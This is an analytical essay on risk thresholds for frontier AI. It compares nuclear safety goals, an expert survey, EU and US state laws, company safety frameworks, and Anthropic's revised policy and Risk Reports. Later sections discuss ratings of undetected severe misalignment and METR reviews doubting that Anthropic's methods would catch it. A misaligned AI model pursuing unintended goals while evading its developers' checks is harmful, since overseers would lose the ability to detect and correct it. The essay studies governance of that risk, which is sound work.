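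The choice between these formulas matters a lot for AI because the feared disasters are so large. For an event that kills 100,000 people, the British formula would set the limit at a yearly probability of 1 in a million, and the Dutch one at 1 in 10 trillion. The forecasters of AI-enabled epidemics thought that more capable AI might add about one percentage point to the yearly risk, which is 10,000 times the British limit. Even if their estimate were a thousand times too high, the added risk would exceed both limits. However, nobody designed these rules for such events. The Swiss limits stop at 10,000 deaths, and Hong Kong allows no chance of an accident with more than 1,000, although the survey notes that an operator may be unable to prove that a probability is exactly zero.

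### How American nuclear regulators use their goals

The NRC's 1986 policy is the main precedent for indirect use. Its central goal is for a nuclear plant to add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden accidental death that people living nearby already face. That risk was about 5 in 10,000 a year in the early 1980s, so the limit is about 5 in 10 million a year. A similar 0.1% goal applies to cancer.

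In 1990 the NRC's commissioners told their staff to use the safety goals to judge the regulations in general, not to license particular plants. The goals shaped the guidelines the NRC uses when it considers new requirements for existing plants. Operators then have to comply with the requirements it adopts, much as an AI company would apply safeguards once a model reached a capability threshold.

To make the goals usable, the staff worked backwards from deaths outside the plant to failures inside it. Core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation, and the containment building should fail in at most one in ten of those cases. These limits together allow at most one accident with both failures per 100,000 years of operation. Engineers can assess whether a plant meets both limits without estimating how many people would die.

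The NRC couldn't always translate its health goals into workable limits. It also proposed that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, and its staff spent years trying to define "large". According to the NRC's history, they concluded that any definition would make the limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals it was meant to represent, and they gave up in 1993. An AI company that derives a capability threshold from a risk threshold could similarly set it too strict or too lax, and would have much poorer risk models for detecting the error.

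Even for reactors, the commissioners judged in 1990 that risk estimates were too uncertain for the numerical goals to serve as licensing standards. Koessler and colleagues similarly advise that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them.

### How far the comparison holds

At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD brought together people from the nuclear and aviation industries, AI developers, the EU AI Office and others to discuss risk thresholds. According to the organisers' summary, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit*, some participants doubted that AI could have limits as precise as those in nuclear power and aviation, because it is new and general-purpose and has little incident data. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss its thresholds.

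The history partly supports that reply. In 1956, American officials had too little experience with power reactors to estimate the probability of an accident. A British expert, F. R. Farmer, suggested a numerical criterion in 1967, eight years before the first full method for calculating reactor risk appeared. The NRC adopted its goals in 1986. So it can be useful to start discussing a limit before anyone can measure the risk. But the process took about 30 years, and frontier AI systems change far more in a year than reactors did in a decade. During those 30 years, nuclear regulators relied on pessimistic assumptions and several layers of protection.

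A shortage of accident data is also less of an obstacle if engineers can borrow data from a similar technology. The hydrogen industry, for example, started with leak rates from oil and gas equipment when it assessed its refuelling stations. Data on what attackers will do is harder to replace. The NRC's 1983 policy left out sabotage and the diversion of nuclear material because there was no basis for measuring those risks, and the commissioners promised instead to do whatever was necessary to keep them very low. AI companies most often set thresholds for biological attacks and cyberattacks, which are also deliberate. The NRC's numerical limits covered only accidents and normal operation, so they are a weaker precedent for these risks.

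## How policymakers, experts and companies responded

Many documents since June 2024 resemble the advice in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, but this isn't evidence that the paper influenced them, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already used capability thresholds when it appeared. Some authors cite the paper only for its definitions, so a citation doesn't necessarily mean that they agree with its advice.

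### What experts thought

The best evidence of agreement comes from an expert survey in September and October 2024. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, invited 379 people from the OECD's network of AI experts and from leading research institutions. Of these, 166 took part and 116 finished. Participants rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

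| Statement, in brief | Average |
|---|---|
| If a system exceeds a risk threshold, the company should examine it further before release | 1.49 |
| Companies may play down risks to stay below a risk threshold | 1.44 |
| The lack of reliable risk estimates makes risk thresholds hard to set and apply | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions about release | 1.22 |
| The limits of model evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set and apply | 1.21 |
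| Risk thresholds should help set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
| Strict rule: no release above the risk threshold | 0.00 |

The experts supported both uses of risk thresholds, but they favored direct use (1.22) much more strongly than indirect use (0.56). Koessler and colleagues recommend the opposite emphasis. The experts may have preferred direct use partly because "inform" commits a company to very little, since it could read a risk estimate and release the model anyway. The average of zero for a strict rule fits the paper's view that an estimate should not settle the decision alone, but that average could mean either that most experts were neutral or that they were split.

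"Risk thresholds for frontier AI" advises companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds because model evaluations are less uncertain than risk estimates. The experts surveyed worried about evaluations almost as much as about risk estimates, which casts some doubt on this reasoning. However, the survey had no question about which problem was worse.

Participants from the private sector were more sceptical of indirect use. On a similar statement, that capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds, they averaged −0.08 and the others 0.70. Only about 25 participants worked in the private sector, but the gap is probably not due to chance (its confidence interval runs from 0.36 to 1.2). Private-sector participants were also less concerned about the limits of evaluations, averaging 0.67 against 1.46 for the others.

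Participants supported an upper limit (rated 1.25), a lower limit (0.91) and the use of ALARP between them (0.90). They strongly opposed letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and mildly opposed leaving it to governments alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that include companies, governments, academics and the people affected (1.08).

The survey is not an independent test of the paper, because Schuett, one of the paper's three authors, led it and the questionnaire drew on a draft of the paper. The questionnaire also included no question about whether thresholds are a good way to govern AI, so it may have led participants to see thresholds as more desirable than they otherwise would have.

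In a parallel public consultation, 45 participants answered open questions. When Schuett and colleagues asked for useful publications, 11 responses named the GovAI paper, more than any other work. A paper on compute thresholds that Koessler co-wrote came second with eight. The people who recommended the GovAI paper found it useful but did not necessarily accept its conclusions. Thirteen participants discussed risk thresholds, and some doubted that such thresholds were practical. One wrote that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability."

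### What lawmakers required

The closest official parallel to the paper's advice is the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that signatories must give the EU AI Office a safety framework that meets the Code's criteria.

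Measure 3.4 of the Code's safety chapter requires a company to estimate the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk (the Act's term for a large-scale risk from the most capable models). The estimate can be a number, a range or a word such as "moderate". Measure 4.1 requires the company to set risk tiers and explain how it will use them to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It must define the tiers by model capabilities, and it may add risk estimates or other measures. It must also justify its approach and leave a safety margin for uncertainty.

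This is close to what Koessler and colleagues proposed, since decisions rest mainly on capabilities, with risk estimates as support. But the Code does not require their first step, which is to state in advance what probability of a given harm would be too high. A company has to estimate risk and argue that it is acceptable, but it could meet both measures without adopting a risk threshold in the paper's sense.

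Markus Anderljung, the paper's third author, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the Code, so the paper's ideas could easily have reached the drafters. That doesn't prove they used any of them. By 2025 the leading companies all had capability thresholds, and the drafters could have copied those instead.

American states have specified how severe a harm must be, but not how likely. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks explaining the thresholds they use to tell whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, but it gives no figure for how likely the incident must be.

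New York's RAISE Act also specifies the harms it covers without setting a probability for them. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered harms of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and it banned the release of a model that would create an "unreasonable risk" of them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

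Both states therefore leave the hardest part of a risk threshold to the companies. In California, a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A vague framework is harder to violate than a precise one, so the law gives companies a reason not to commit to a number.

### What companies committed to

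The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, cited the GovAI paper twice in its February 2025 brief, once on the purpose of thresholds and once for the definition of a risk threshold. It also agreed with much of the paper, calling capability thresholds an "effective compromise" between compute and risk thresholds. The Forum expected risk thresholds to become a more direct basis for decisions if reliable estimates became available.

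But the Forum didn't ask its members to follow the paper's more demanding advice, which was to define risk thresholds now and use them to help set their capability thresholds.

The Forum described another option, the outcome-based threshold, which Meta had adopted that month. A company lists the outcomes it must prevent and the scenarios that could lead to them, then tests whether its model would uniquely enable one of those scenarios. Like a risk model, this approach ties capability to a particular harm, but it doesn't require the company to estimate how often anyone would attempt the scenario.

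By December 2025, twelve companies had frameworks that Stelling and colleagues could score against 65 criteria. None of the twelve stated how much risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. Several gave part of the answer:

- xAI set a limit for misuse at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but gave no probability.
- OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It did not specify an acceptable probability of such harm.
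- Google DeepMind tied its capability thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" and defined neither "heightened" nor "severe". For misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend, it set no criteria for acceptable risk, because it regarded those thresholds as exploratory.

Companies were more willing to quantify capability. OpenAI, for example, had a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model would cross it if it produced a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustained that pace for several months. But no company adequately argued that its thresholds and safeguards together would keep risk below a stated limit, which is the purpose of using risk thresholds indirectly.

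Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, a non-profit that helped G42, one of the companies they assessed, write its framework. They took their criteria from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, and a developer who considers those industries a poor guide to AI may reject them. The finding about probabilities is harder to dispute, since anyone can check whether a framework contains a probability.

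The scores also suggest that the problem is partly a lack of good methods for analysing risk. A framework that combined the best parts of all twelve would score 75% on governance but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk. Companies could therefore improve their governance a great deal by copying each other, but copying would help much less with risk analysis.

### Anthropic's trouble with capability thresholds

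Anthropic had more experience with capability thresholds than any other company, and in February 2026 it rewrote its policy. One reason it gave was that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results weren't good evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

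Anthropic had similar trouble with its threshold for automated AI research. On 10 February 2026, it concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but conceded that ruling out a crossing had become difficult and required more subjective judgements than it would like.

This weakens the paper's main practical argument, that companies should rely on capability thresholds because they can tell fairly reliably whether a model has crossed them. But Anthropic would have needed the same ambiguous evidence about biology to estimate risk, so it doesn't follow that the company should have relied on risk estimates instead.

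Anthropic also had a motive not to find that a model had crossed a threshold, because under its old policy that could mean very costly safeguards or even a pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the GovAI researchers Williams and Freund, describes this as one of the company's own reasons for rewriting the policy. Koessler and colleagues worried that risk thresholds would tempt companies to underestimate risk, and capability thresholds evidently create the same temptation when the tests are ambiguous.

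The old policy implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptably low, and the new one dropped this. Anthropic argued that if one company paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. It also cited a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards that no company could achieve alone. Anthropic didn't mention the GovAI paper in its explanation. In April 2026 it clarified that it was still free to pause if it saw fit.

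The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For known kinds of biological and chemical weapons, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models, whether used or stolen, won't make individuals and small teams "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. This is in effect a qualitative limit on marginal risk. Anthropic doesn't promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations regardless of what others do.

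Williams and Freund at first disliked the rewrite, mainly because dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They came to see it more favourably. The old policy already let Anthropic relax its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, and they thought it better to admit this than to retain a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still worried that other companies would weaken their own commitments without becoming more transparent in return. Anderljung commented on their assessment before publication, so it is not entirely independent of the paper.

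### Risk ratings without a limit

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months in place of the old commitment. Each report must assess the risk that remains from each main threat after safeguards, assess the overall risk, and explain whether the benefits justify it. This resembles using a risk threshold directly, except that Anthropic has not stated a limit to compare its estimate with.

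The policy also allows Anthropic to go ahead when the risk from the industry as a whole is high, partly on the grounds that its own models add little to that risk. Koessler and colleagues warned that this reasoning could make every company reckless. As a check, Anthropic must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors'. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body that helps oversee the company) must also approve the report.

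Anthropic has said that its Risk Reports "quantify risk", but most of the ratings are words. In its *Risk Report* (2026) for August, Anthropic rates it "very unlikely" that there is severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour in general and has gone unnoticed, and "somewhat likely" that the company would prevent such misalignment from causing a catastrophe. One reader might take these phrases to mean 1% and 70%, which leaves a 0.3% chance that the misalignment exists and Anthropic fails to contain it. Another might take them to mean 5% and 55%, which leaves 2.25%, over seven times as much, so the two could agree with the report's ratings but disagree about whether the risk is acceptable.

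Even so, a rating of overall risk can reflect factors that a capability threshold can't, such as the strength of safeguards. The security blog ai.rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), noted that Anthropic had raised its risk rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in the classifiers meant to block dangerous requests. The models had not become more capable, but one of the safeguards had been weaker than Anthropic thought.

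Anthropic also raised its rating for misalignment in August, from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the new rating on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that "low" was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. If so, the rating could become wrong as the models improve. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

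The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

METR has also disputed Anthropic's judgements on automated research. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February, did not adequately support its rating of the risk from such research. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

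By then Anthropic had defined that kind of threshold more precisely. One way to cross it is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because of automation. If AI normally improved ninefold in a year, by a measure that combines computing power and efficiency, it would improve 81-fold in a year at double speed. A company can also cross the threshold by expecting such a doubling, so even a numerical capability threshold can depend on a forecast.

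### The wider criticism

Ziosi and colleagues argued more broadly in April 2026 that safety practices for frontier AI often depart from established risk management and may even undermine it. In the standards they draw on, an organisation first chooses its criteria for acceptable risk, then analyses its risks and compares the results with those criteria. Koessler and colleagues recommend the same order, and criticise companies for setting capability thresholds without first choosing such criteria.

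This support for the paper isn't fully independent. Ziosi and colleagues cite earlier work by Koessler and Schuett when they criticise industry practices, and one of them, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, also helped score the company frameworks.

They sort the open problems by cause: researchers may not agree on the science, AI practice may conflict with established methods, or companies may fail to do what everyone agrees they should. Any of these could explain why companies haven't set probability limits. Better forecasting would help if companies don't know how to estimate the risk, but it would do little if they can already estimate it roughly and don't want to commit to a limit.
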